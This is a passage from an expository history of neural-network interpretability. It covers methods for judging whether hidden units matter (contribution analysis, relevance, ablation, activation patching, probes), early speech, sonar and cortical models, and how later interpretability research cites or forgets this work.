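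A and B are 0.2 apart, as are C and D, but the two pairs join only at a distance of 0.82. A cluster analysis therefore produces a tree that clearly separates A and B from C and D. The network, however, gives one answer for A and C and the opposite answer for B and D. Fixing unit 1 at 0.5 for every input would remove the tree's main division without changing any output. Fixing unit 2 at 0.5 would keep that division but make all four outputs 0.5.

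Trained weights are seldom exactly zero, but some can be close to zero in a network with more hidden units than it needs. A unit with a very small outgoing weight receives hardly any error correction and may keep much of its random starting behaviour. Two units can also cancel each other's effects. In a recurrent network, a unit with no weight to the output might still affect later outputs, because the context units pass its activity on to the next step.

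### Reading weights, errors and contributions

The simplest check is to look at a unit's outgoing weights, but large weights don't always mean that the network needs the unit. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* lists several reasons. The effects of the weights may cancel, or the receiving units may already be so strongly on or off that more input hardly changes them. The receiving units may themselves have small outgoing weights. And if the sending unit's activity barely varies, a bias could replace it.

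The network's errors, such as the vowel confusions that Rosenberg recorded, are another kind of evidence and can count against a tree. In the example above, the tree puts A next to B, so a reader would wrongly expect the network to confuse them.

Dennis Sanger's contribution analysis of 1989 combines activities with weights. Shultz and Elman explain that Sanger multiplied three numbers for each hidden unit, output unit and input pattern:

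contribution = w × a × (2t − 1)

Here w is the outgoing weight, a is the hidden unit's activity and t is the target, 0 or 1. The last factor is 1 when the output should be on and −1 when it should be off, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards its target. In the example, unit 1 contributes 0 for every input. Unit 2 contributes 12 for A and C, and −8 for B and D, where the bias has to outweigh it. Grouping the inputs by these contributions puts A with C and B with D, as the output does.

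Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk and ran principal component analysis on slices of the resulting table. The slice for an output unit showed which hidden units jointly contributed to it, and the slice for a hidden unit showed which outputs it contributed to.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks with direct connections that bypass hidden layers. Three of these networks learned to judge whether the sum of two numbers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. In all three, the contributions formed three clusters, one for each answer. The hidden unit mainly helped to separate "equal" from "unequal".

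Those clusters are less impressive than they look, because the formula includes the target. The networks had two output units, with targets of on-off for "greater", off-on for "less" and on-on for "equal". Even a bias, whose activity never changes, would therefore have three different patterns of contributions. This resembles the problem with NETtalk's articulatory targets. Shultz and Elman noticed a related difficulty with a network trained to tell two interlocking spirals apart. Scaling by the target seemed to obscure the solution, and they suggested leaving the target out, since a network has no information about it while computing its answer.

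### What happens when a unit is removed

Mozer and Smolensky defined the *relevance* of a unit as the increase in error when it is removed:

ρ = E(without the unit) − E(with the unit)

In the example, let the targets be 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D, and let the error be the sum of the absolute differences between outputs and targets. The full network's error is about 0.48. Removing unit 1 leaves the error unchanged, so that unit's relevance is 0. Removing unit 2 makes every output fall almost to 0 and raises the error to 2, so unit 2's relevance is about 1.52.

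Measuring relevance this way requires a pass through the whole training set for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore gave each unit a coefficient α that multiplies its activity. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no effect. They estimated relevance from how fast the error rises as α starts to decrease from 1. This rate is −∂E/∂α at α = 1, which back-propagation can compute for all units at once.

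They tested the estimate on a network with four inputs, of which only A was needed. B and C were merely correlated with the correct answer. These are averages over 100 training runs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

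The weights follow the correlations in the training data, but only input A has appreciable relevance. The objection that hidden-unit analyses merely mirror the data would therefore largely apply to a diagram of these weights, but the relevance measure identifies the one input that the network needs.

In another test, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. The rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, which makes sense because the rule alone gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 cases. When Mozer and Smolensky used squared error instead, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception. This happened because the slope of the squared error shrinks as an output approaches its target, and the network had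 learned the 15 ordinary cases more thoroughly. A measure of use can therefore rank units wrongly even in a network with only two hidden units.

Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that they could often remove a hidden unit and still meet their performance criterion, even with no retraining. They took this as a sign that the network had not spread its solution over all the units. But low relevance can also mean that several units do the same job. As Hinton noted, weight decay sometimes splits a job between two nearly identical units. Removing one of them might do little harm, but removing both would be disastrous.

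Removing one hidden unit at a time from a large network can make every unit look useless. Bullinaria describes a study with Nick Chater that divided each hidden unit's contribution by the total input to the output unit. If the ratio exceeds 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the total and so changes the answer. In the smallest networks that could do their test task, every input pattern depended on at least one such contribution, but in networks with more than 150 hidden units, no pattern did.

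### Bullinaria's reading network

Bullinaria's network, which was related to NETtalk, had 300 hidden units and a separate output unit for each phoneme in each of two output positions. It allowed an unusually direct comparison of methods. Its cluster tree grouped "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced their different vowels correctly. Bullinaria also doubted whether clustering the hidden vectors made much sense, because the distances between them were so similar. For the letter-sound means, these distances averaged 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

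Principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they misplaced many of the same exceptions. The first three components accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance. Principal component analysis also does not use the outgoing weights, so a direction in which the hidden vectors vary greatly may have no effect on the output.

Bullinaria then tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates groups chosen in advance. With 160 examples of long and short *i*, it separated the two sounds perfectly. But it did equally well when he assigned the examples to two groups at random. In a space of 300 dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate so few points, whatever their labels.

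More data did not solve the problem. Bullinaria generated 14,766 real and invented words and adjusted the direction step by step until it classified all of them correctly. The same adjustment could find a direction that separated random groups. The direction for the real groups was 63 degrees away from the one the network used, and its borderline cases did not match those of the network's output. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angle was 3 degrees and no direction could separate the random groups. Spare hidden units thus make it easier to find a feature that has little effect on the network's output.

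The network uses the directions given by its output weights. Bullinaria therefore plotted words by the total input to each phoneme's output unit, which must agree with the network's output. Every word fell on the correct side of the border between long and short *i*, but exceptions such as "pint" were close to it. The method is less simple for networks that represent each phoneme as a pattern across several output units, as the original NETtalk did with its articulatory codes.

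The plots also helped explain what happened when Bullinaria damaged the network in one way, by multiplying all weights and thresholds by a number below 1. The hidden activities drifted towards 0.5, and the words moved almost in parallel towards the region where no phoneme is on. Words near a border crossed it first, so the earliest errors were mostly on rare exceptions, which the network tended to pronounce as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

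Bullinaria compared six forms of damage. Shrinking the weights by a constant factor or amount, adding noise, and randomly removing connections or hidden units all affected exceptions more than regular words. Capping the largest weights did not, because it affected different words by very different amounts. None of the six reproduced phonological dyslexia, in which people can read familiar words but not invented ones.

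The damage results support the output-weight plots more than the tree. The tree misplaces "pint", whereas the plots show why the network gets it right and why that correct output is fragile. But Bullinaria used the plots to explain the errors after seeing them. The damage also affected the whole network, so it could not show whether the output depends on one particular feature.

### Causal tests on single features

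In a causal test, the researcher changes one internal activity or weight and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The simplest kind is *ablation*, which removes an activity or feature. The researcher must choose a replacement, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares four options: zero, the average activity, random noise, and an activity recorded on another input.

The choice of replacement value can alter the result. Unit 2 in the example always has an activity of 0.4 or 0.6. Setting it to zero turns the output off for every input, while setting it to its average of 0.5 makes every output 0.5. Zero is far outside the unit's normal range, so the response to it may be a poor guide to how the network normally works. *The Hydra Effect* describes using the unit's activity on another input as probably the most principled choice, because the network does produce such activities.

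*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that ablation tests whether a network uses a concept, but not how. *Activation patching* can reveal more. The researcher copies an activity from the run for one input into the run for another and predicts the new answer. Copying unit 2's activity from B into the run for A changes the output from 0.88 to 0.12, which is B's answer. Copying unit 1's activity from C changes nothing.

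Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on an image network trained to count squares and rectangles. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property, here the number of objects, from the network's hidden vectors. In the middle layers, probes predicted the count poorly from the vectors at an object's position, but copying one of these vectors from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the network's answer from one to two. In the final layers, probes were over 90 per cent accurate at the same positions, but patching the vectors there had no effect.

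Huang and Chang suggest that by the final layers, the network has already moved the information it needs to the position where it computes its answer. They tested one trained network on 20 pairs of images, and patching often failed to restore the full count when the images contained three or four objects. But their results show that a feature can be easy to read where the network no longer uses it and hard to read where the network does use it.

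### Readable features that turn out to be idle

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied small networks that complete sequences of nested brackets. Probes partly recovered each position's nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67. Removing the direction that carried this information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's access to the one opening bracket that needed closing reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random position.

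When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by their probes from the calculation that determines which earlier bracket the network attends to, its attention to the correct bracket collapsed, which suggests that the network uses depth. A feature can therefore seem unused if the researcher removes it in the wrong place.

Language models show a similar gap between what a probe detects and what affects the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Google's Gemma 2 while the model followed an instruction to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal vectors into features. They ranked these features twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12 per cent of the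 top features were the same in both rankings.

Removing the features that appeared in both rankings reversed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on reversed 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the rest, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent. The features that only the probe relied on therefore had some effect on the answers, but how well a feature matched the probe was a poor predictor of its effect.

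*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found an even weaker connection in networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Many properties of the puzzles could be read from the hidden activity, but removing the corresponding features had weak effects or effects similar to those of random removals.

An intervention on a feature can fail even if the network uses that feature. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers tried to push a language model towards a different answer by changing information in its internal state. As a check specified in advance, they made the change at a point where it should have worked, but it altered none of 400 answers, so they drew no causal conclusion. Without that check, they might have reported that the model did not use the information.

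### What a test of the famous networks would look like

In Hinton's network, both families share the relation units, so when the question changes from Colin's aunts to Alfonso's, only the six person-coding units can pass the difference on to the later layers. The network gives different answers, so it must use some difference between its codes for Colin and Alfonso. But this doesn't show that it relies on unit 1, which Hinton labelled as nationality. One could test that by copying unit 1's activity from Alfonso's code into Colin's and asking for Colin's aunts. If the label is right, the answer should move from Margaret and Jennifer towards Alfonso's aunts.

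Elman's later network would allow a similar test. The second principal component of its hidden vectors marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. After "boys who Mary chases", one could set that component to its value after "boy who Mary chases" and leave the others unchanged. The network should then predict a singular verb. If it still predicted a plural one, the subject's number could be read from that component, but changing the component would not be enough to control agreement. The number might also be encoded elsewhere in the hidden vector.

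No one appears to have published a causal test of this kind on a rebuilt family-tree network or on Elman's word-prediction networks. The closest work is *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026). Among other networks, they studied ten recurrent networks, of a later type than Elman's, that were trained to reverse lists of letters. All ten reversed new lists perfectly.

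McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network's hidden vectors combine each item with its position. Simply adding up vectors for words would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. They used a formula that Smolensky, one of the study's authors, had proposed in 1990:

**E** = W(Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

Here **f**ᵢ is a vector for an item, such as *cats*, and **r**ᵢ is a vector for its role, such as *subject*. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so *cats* as subject and *cats* as object give different tables of products. The formula adds these tables, and W and **b** convert the sum into a vector of the right size.

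McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the hidden vectors, then replaced those vectors with the ones the formula produced. The output stayed largely the same in both small networks and large language models. This is stronger evidence than a cluster tree that a network uses the structure, because the rest of the network computed its output from the replacement vectors.

They also used the formula to make targeted edits in a language model. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of *clever* so that it described the lawyer. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

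## Whether the finding holds beyond small, hand-made tasks

Hinton drew the two family trees himself, and Elman wrote the program that generated his sentences. The generations and nouns found in their networks' hidden layers were therefore regularities that the two researchers had put into the data. These results don't show that a network would find comparable regularities in data that nobody had cleaned up. NETtalk is a partial exception because English spelling is real and messy, but its input was still clean letters. Other networks of the late 1980s provide a better test because they learned from recorded speech, sonar echoes, shaded images, and the signals that reach one area of a monkey's brain.

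### Recorded syllables

Speech is harder than text because the same consonant makes a different sound wave before each vowel. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser used 505 recordings of one man saying nine syllables, which paired *b*, *d* and *g* with the vowels *a*, *i* and *u*. They turned each recording into a grid of 16 frequency bands by 20 time steps, or 320 input numbers. They trained the network on half the recordings and tested it on the other half.

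Networks with between two and six hidden units learned to label the training recordings perfectly, but mislabelled 16 per cent of the syllables in the test recordings. The error rates were 7.9 per cent for networks that named only the consonant and 1.5 per cent for those that named only the vowel. Randomly distorting the training sounds, in proportion to each input value, reduced the three error rates to 10, 5 and 0.3 per cent respectively.

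In a further experiment, Elman and Zipser cut a consonant part and a vowel part out of every recording. They gave each of the resulting 18 kinds of sound, such as the *d* or the *i* from *di*, a random nine-digit binary code as its target. Random codes avoid the flaw in the original NETtalk, whose targets already put similar sounds together. One of the six hidden units came on for all nine kinds of consonant and stayed off for all nine kinds of vowel. Another came on only for the three kinds of *d*. A third indicated a *g* when the consonant unit was also on and the vowel *i* when it was off.

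The consonant unit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the consonant parts all came from the first 32 milliseconds of the syllable and the vowel parts from a stretch much later, so the two classes may already have been far apart in the input. Elman and Zipser report neither a cluster analysis of the inputs nor an untrained baseline. The *d* unit is better evidence, since the acoustic pattern of *d* varies a good deal with the following vowel and the training gave the network no information that the three kinds of *d* belonged together. But it is only one unit in one network, and with so few random codes, the codes for the three *d*'s might have shared some digits by chance.

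Elman and Zipser also retrained their networks on the nine syllables from new starting weights. The units' responses differed each time, as in NETtalk, but some response patterns recurred often and others never appeared. For example, units sometimes responded only to *a* or only to *i*, but never only to *u*.

### Speech without labels

Labels are a form of help from the experimenter, so Elman and Zipser trained networks to reproduce their own input, a task that needs no labels. They called this identity mapping. With 320 inputs, 320 outputs and at most ten hidden units, the network has to compress each sound, and the compressed version may pick out features of speech.

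The hidden units corresponded only partly to vowels and consonants. In the network Elman and Zipser show, one of the six hidden units responded strongly to syllables with *a*, and two others responded to two of the consonants but not the third. Two units could not be described in terms of vowels and consonants. Elman and Zipser called such units "enigmatic" and found them quite common. In networks with fewer hidden units, the units were more closely tied to particular sounds.

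Elman and Zipser then also removed the division into syllables. A network with eight hidden units learned to reproduce stretches of speech from 15 minutes of continuous reading, which supplied about 140,000 different input patterns. The hidden units' activations stayed steady for roughly the length of a syllable, but Elman and Zipser had difficulty saying what any of the units tracked.

To test whether the hidden units had kept useful information, the researchers ran the nine original syllables through the trained network and taught a second network to name the syllables from the hidden vectors alone. The second network had an error rate of 13.5 per cent, mostly because of trouble with *ga*, and 5.8 per cent when that syllable was excluded. The hidden vectors therefore preserved the identity of most syllables, even though nobody could interpret the units. The test doesn't establish how much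 of this was learned, because the second network received 70 successive hidden vectors (560 numbers) for each syllable, and a random mixture of the original sound might also have preserved enough to tell nine syllables apart.

The last experiments dropped even the frequency analysis. The network received 50 successive values of the raw sound wave, spanning five milliseconds, and had to reproduce them through 20 hidden units. On a four-second sentence, its output had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. Most of the units responded to the parts of the spectrum that matter for speech, though they did not split the sound into pure tones as a standard frequency analysis would.

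The features became harder to name as the experimenters supplied less structure. To their credit, Elman and Zipser printed the units that were hard to interpret next to the clear ones. Researchers had more reason to publish striking units, because a unit for *d* makes a better figure than a unit with no clear role. The published examples from these years therefore probably overstate how often a hidden unit could be interpreted.

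### Sonar echoes from a cylinder and a rock

Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski used a network to classify sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes to their published data set, describes 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, recorded from many angles. Each echo is a list of 60 numbers that give the energy in successive frequency bands.

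Gorman and Sejnowski tested networks of different sizes in two ways. In one series they divided the echoes at random. In the other they balanced the training and test sets, so that both contained echoes from all the angles. These are the percentages of test echoes that the networks classified correctly:

| Hidden units | Random division | Balanced angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
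| 3 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

With balanced angles, a network with 12 hidden units scored 17 points higher than one with only direct connections, so the hidden layer contributed something that direct connections could not. With a random division, the gain was under eight points, and the results varied widely from one division to another. A simple program that gave each echo the label of the most similar known echo got 82.7 per cent right. Three trained human listeners scored between 88 and 97 per cent, although they may have used information in the raw signal that is missing from the 60 numbers.

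Wisniewski, DeLong and colleagues (2013) write in *Exploring the capacity of neural networks to recognize objects from dolphin echoes* that the hidden units in Gorman and Sejnowski's networks detected features similar to those that human listeners reported using. Listeners are a useful outside check because they learn from the same sounds without knowing what the network has learned, though they can describe only the cues they have words for.

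Wisniewski and colleagues trained 20 networks, each with 30 hidden units, on echoes of dolphin-like clicks from objects made of wood, copper and ceramic. Most people who had learned the same task said they used frequency and timbre, and only some mentioned loudness. The weights into the networks' hidden units did not favor frequency in this way, but reflected a combination of frequency and amplitude. The networks identified all three objects above chance from four new angles. However, like the human listeners, they received feedback on every trial, so they could have learned about the new angles during the test.

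The same study includes a check on how much of the grouping was already in the echoes. A different type of network, which sorts inputs by similarity and never receives the objects' names, gave some of the wood, copper and ceramic echoes their own places on its map, but other places held a mixture of objects. Acoustic similarity therefore accounted for only part of the classification.

### Hidden units that resembled neurons

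Researchers could compare two further networks with neurons that physiologists had already recorded. Other people can measure a neuron's response for themselves, whereas the categories in a cluster tree come from the person reading it.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to compute a surface's curvature from the shading in its image. The hidden units came to respond to patterns of light much as certain cells in the visual cortex do. Physiologists usually call those cells edge or bar detectors, but these units were helping to compute curvature. The inputs that excite a unit may suggest the wrong function, but Lehky and Sejnowski could identify this one because they also examined each unit's "projective field", meaning the units it sends its activity to. The task was more realistic than learning a family tree, though the images showed simple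 geometrical surfaces rather than natural scenes.

Andersen and Zipser (1988) had more physiological data to compare with in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations for visual-motor integration*. To reach for a light, an animal needs to know where the light is relative to its head, but the image on the retina moves whenever the eyes do. In the simplest case, adding the light's position on the retina to the position of the eyes gives its position relative to the head. If the light is 10 degrees to the right on the retina and the eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left, the light is 10 degrees to the left relative to the head.

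In area 7a, a region at the back of a monkey's parietal lobe, Andersen had found neurons that responded to light on a particular part of the retina, called the receptive field. The strength of the response also depended on where the eyes were pointing. To a good approximation, a neuron's activity was

A = G(eye position) × W(position on the retina)

where W describes the receptive field and G, the "gain", scales the response up or down. For many neurons the gain rose steadily in one direction of gaze, so a plot of it over different eye positions formed a tilted plane. No single neuron indicated where the light was relative to the head for every eye position. Only the activity of many together did.

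The network received a 10 × 10 grid of retinal positions and four eye-position signals, and learned to output position relative to the head. Its hidden units developed the same kind of code. Their receptive fields stayed fixed on the retina, and eye position scaled their responses by a roughly planar gain. In *Modeling Cortical Computation with Backpropagation*, Zipser recalls that he had not expected this, and that he had included a hidden layer although the task did not require one. By his account, the hidden units matched the properties of about half the neurons in the area in considerable detail.

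Part of the match does not depend on learning. According to Andersen and Zipser, eye position changes a unit's response to light because of the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose a light adds 2 to a unit's total input. If eye position has set the total to −5, the light raises the unit's activity from 0.007 to 0.047, a rise of 0.04. If eye position has set it to −4, the same light raises the activity from 0.018 to 0.119, a rise of 0.10. The second rise is two and a half times as large, although the unit only adds its inputs. Any logistic unit that receives both signals and operates on the low part of the curve will behave this way, whatever its weights.

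Andersen and Zipser looked at the network's receptive fields before training. The most irregular receptive fields of real neurons, which had several separate peaks, resembled those of the untrained network and seldom appeared in the trained one. So a hidden unit can resemble a neuron without having learned anything. The smoother receptive fields are better evidence that training had an effect, though Andersen and Zipser made the comparison by eye.

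The model also never produced the gains found in about 22 per cent of the neurons, which peaked at one eye position. Andersen and Zipser had to run versions with different thresholds and output codes to reproduce all three ways the neurons' background activity varied. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a single version had reproduced all three.

The result also doesn't depend on back-propagation, which few people thought the brain could carry out. *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a* reports a network trained with one overall reward signal instead of a separate error for each output. The network learned the task, and its hidden units again responded very much like neurons in area 7a. This suggests that the code comes from the task and the network's layout more than from a particular training rule.

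### Sounds and articulation in later speech models

The speech models closest to identity mapping today also learn from unlabelled recordings, but they do so by predicting parts of the sound that the training program hides. In *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, Cho, Wu, Mohamed and Anumanchipalli (2023) compared such models with measurements of tongue, lip and jaw movements taken with small sensors. They fitted a weighted sum of the hidden activities to each sensor's position. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured positions, and five minutes of recordings were enough to reach 0.77.

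This link to articulation is stronger than the one Rosenberg found in NETtalk. His vowel chart came from ten averages and could largely be derived from the spelling, while this comparison tracks movements from moment to moment. But the movements also shape the sound, so much of the information about them is already in the input. A weighted sum of the raw sound, or of an untrained network's activity, could produce some of the same correlation, so the correlation alone does not show how much the model learned.

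### Word classes in what one child heard

In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong, Kim and Lake (2023) directly tested whether word classes like Elman's also form in networks trained on natural speech rather than sentences built from templates. They used transcripts of speech recorded over many months by a camera on one child's head. The networks formed separate clusters for nouns, transitive verbs and intransitive verbs, and smaller clusters for categories such as animals and clothing. They also learned some grammar, including which determiners go with which nouns.

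Some of the networks also received images from the camera, the kind of information about the world that Elman had suggested adding. The images helped them predict words a little better, especially nouns and verbs, but did not fundamentally change how they represented language. Words alone seem to be enough for a network to learn at least the broad word classes.

The study answers the worry about hand-made sentences, but not the objection that the groups mirror the data. Redington and colleagues had already found similar word classes in speech around children just by counting which words occur near each other. Words whose class changes with context, such as those that can be a noun or a verb, would test whether the networks go beyond such counts.

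### Kinship in large language models

The modern evidence is thinnest for kinship, where the clearest result concerns sex. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to look for consistent directions in Meta's Llama 2. The differences within male-female pairs lined up with one another far better than the differences between randomly chosen words. Adding the male-to-female direction to the model's internal state after "Long live the" moved its prediction from "king" towards "queen". This provided a causal test, which the early analyses of kinship lacked.

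Hinton's network did not code the sex of the person in the question because its task did not require it, whereas English text requires that information at every "he" and "she". I know of no comparably well-known test for generation and branch of the family, the features that stood out in his diagram.

Large models can also recall a family relation in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, on celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, GPT-4 named the parent correctly 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is close to Marcus's complaint about Cain and Abel. Models can draw the reverse conclusion when the original fact is in the prompt, so the gap lies in what training stores. A feature for *parent* that worked in both directions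 would have closed it.

Elman's finding has the best modern counterpart of the three, because it reappeared in much the same form on speech that nobody had composed for the purpose. The link between speech models and articulation comes second, and kinship comes last, with one well-supported feature that Hinton's network did not have. In their chapter for *Perspectives in Memory Research*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg had expected something similar for brains. They thought the style of coding, such as how widely a network spreads its information, could well be general, but the actual codes were probably specific to each circuit.

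## How far the finding was forgotten, and why

Cognitive scientists never stopped using the networks from the early hidden-unit analyses and arguing about them, and some of the researchers who developed neural language models credited Hinton and Elman by name. But the common belief that researchers forgot the analyses until work on interpreting networks revived in the 2010s is largely true of those who now study the inner workings of large networks. Their papers seldom cite Hinton's family trees, NETtalk or Elman's word groups.

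### What later papers cite

The most direct evidence is in the reference lists of later work. Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show what activates the hidden units of an image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Karpathy, Johnson and Li looked for readable units in networks trained on text in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) recount the history of such research.

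| Later work | Cites Hinton's family trees | Cites NETtalk | Cites Elman (1990) | Oldest work on artificial neural networks cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | no | no | no | 1989 |
| Karpathy and colleagues | no | no | no | 1985 |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | no | no | no | 2013 |
| Mueller and colleagues | only the *Nature* paper | no | yes | 1985 |

NETtalk is missing from all four lists. Zeiler and Fergus also leave out Lehky and Sejnowski's 1988 network for shading, which would have been a closer precedent because it dealt with images and its hidden units resembled cells in the visual cortex. The earliest work they mention on visualising a unit's preferred input dates from 2006.

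Karpathy and colleagues described their study as the first, to their knowledge, to examine what networks with long short-term memory learn from real-world data. These are recurrent networks with memory cells and gates that control what each cell keeps. One cell tracked the length of a line of text, and others became active inside quotation marks or brackets. The claim to be first doesn't cover Elman's work, which used a simpler type of network and artificial sentences. But the paper cites nothing by Elman, even though its simplest networks compute their hidden vectors by nearly the same rule as his.

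The history by Saphra and Wiegreffe starts in 2016, with studies of linguistic structure in recurrent networks. They note that popular guides to interpreting language models often begin their reading lists even later, in 2021 or 2022.

Mueller and colleagues start much earlier, writing that the 1986 *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "arguably represents the first mechanistic interpretability study". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activity how it computes its answers. They also describe Elman's networks as an example of researchers using carefully designed data to make a network interpretable. So at least one recent history places two of the three famous cases at the beginning of the field.

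Mueller and colleagues' account of the period is not entirely accurate. They write that the 1986 researchers inspected each activity and weight and labelled the rule each one encoded. That fits the small symmetry network, but in the family-tree network Hinton named only a few units and left the whole central layer unexplained. They also write that interest in causal methods based on interventions had not yet developed, because networks were often simple enough to understand directly. But in 1988 Mozer and Smolensky had already tested units by removing them, in a paper that Mueller and colleagues cite only as a method for making networks smaller.

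*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which made superposition a standard idea, covers a shorter history. It credits earlier research on interpretable features in word embeddings and in the neurons of several types of network. It also discusses the ambiguity of the term "distributed representation", and gives as an example of influential early work a 2013 position paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which appeared 27 years after Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart published a chapter with that term as its title.

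### What a missing citation can show

Researchers can stop citing a result without forgetting it, because the idea has become so familiar that they no longer name its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Something like this seems to have happened to Hinton's way of reading weights. Zeiler and Fergus call it common practice to visualise the features of an image network's first layer. Each weight into a first-layer unit corresponds to one pixel, so the weights can be drawn as a picture. Hinton's diagram was similarly readable because each weight corresponded to one person.

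The total citation count of Elman's 1990 paper would be a poor measure of how many readers knew that its hidden vectors formed noun and verb groups. The paper also introduced a type of network, and many people cite it only for that. Mueller and colleagues cite it for both the network and the analysis of hidden vectors.

Repeated mistakes are better evidence of forgetting. In the late 2010s, many researchers trained probes to find out what linguistic information a network's hidden vectors contained. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics soon objected that these studies lacked proper baselines. Without careful design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had published a cluster tree from an untrained network in 1988, and Kolen had centred his 1994 criticism on untrained networks. If the researchers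 who designed the first probes had known this work, they would have had good reason to include an untrained baseline.

Other controls remained in use independently of the old debate. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with models that count which character follows each run of up to 20 characters, which is close to the comparison the Edinburgh critics had wanted for Elman's network. On Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had an average prediction error of 1.077, against 1.195 for the 20-character model. But such counts were already standard in language modelling, so researchers could think of using them without having read Chater or Finch. Karpathy and colleagues applied the counts only to the predictions. They did not check whether the readable cells would appear in an untrained network, or whether switching one off would change the output.

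### Where the work stayed in use

Cognitive scientists kept returning to the three networks while they were supposedly forgotten. In 1998, Marcus and Phillips both used networks like Hinton's to argue that people can learn things such networks cannot. That year, Laakso and Cottrell also worked out how to compare the hidden vectors of different networks. Twenty years later, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli explained mathematically how broad categories form before narrow ones. In 2023, a textbook simulation of the family-tree task was still available, and Wang and colleagues gave their study of one child's language a title that echoes Elman's.

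Distributed representations also became part of language models. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that gave each word a learned list of numbers, combined the lists for the preceding words in a hidden layer, and predicted the next word. They traced the idea of distributed representations for symbols to Hinton's 1986 paper and Elman's 1990 paper. In 2013 one of the word2vec papers cited Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 work as one of the earliest uses of word representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that word2vec set off a wave of interest in interpreting word vectors, and that this work still influences how researchers interpret networks. Interpretability researchers who start from word embeddings have therefore inherited Hinton's idea indirectly.

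Researchers who study recurrent networks also kept using the Reber grammar. "Long Short-Term Memory", the 1997 paper that introduced LSTM networks, tested them on a harder version of it. Tiňo and colleagues cited the early cluster analyses when they built predictors from untrained networks. Researchers also returned to Elman's question about agreement between distant words. A 2016 paper, one of the first in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, tested whether LSTM networks could learn such dependencies.

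Two years later, according to Mueller and colleagues, Mario Giulianelli and others trained a probe on a language model's hidden vectors and then used the probe to modify the model's activity. They were studying how such models keep track of agreement, so their work came close to the causal test that no one ever ran on Elman's own networks. Mueller and colleagues count the study among the first signs of the current interest in causal methods.

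Some of the original participants also remained active, such as Smolensky, who worked on the 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues.

### Hinton's own account of the ancestry

Hinton has done more than anyone else to keep the family-tree network publicly known. He used the family trees in his 2012 online course on neural networks to introduce the problem of predicting the next word. An undated summary of one of his later talks, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, reports that he traced large language models back to his "tiny" family-tree network of 1985. In this account, words become lists of features, and the features interact to predict the next word. He also presented the network as a way to reconcile two theories of meaning. In one, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and in the other, it is a set of features. The training data contain only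 relations between people, and the network forms features to predict those relations.

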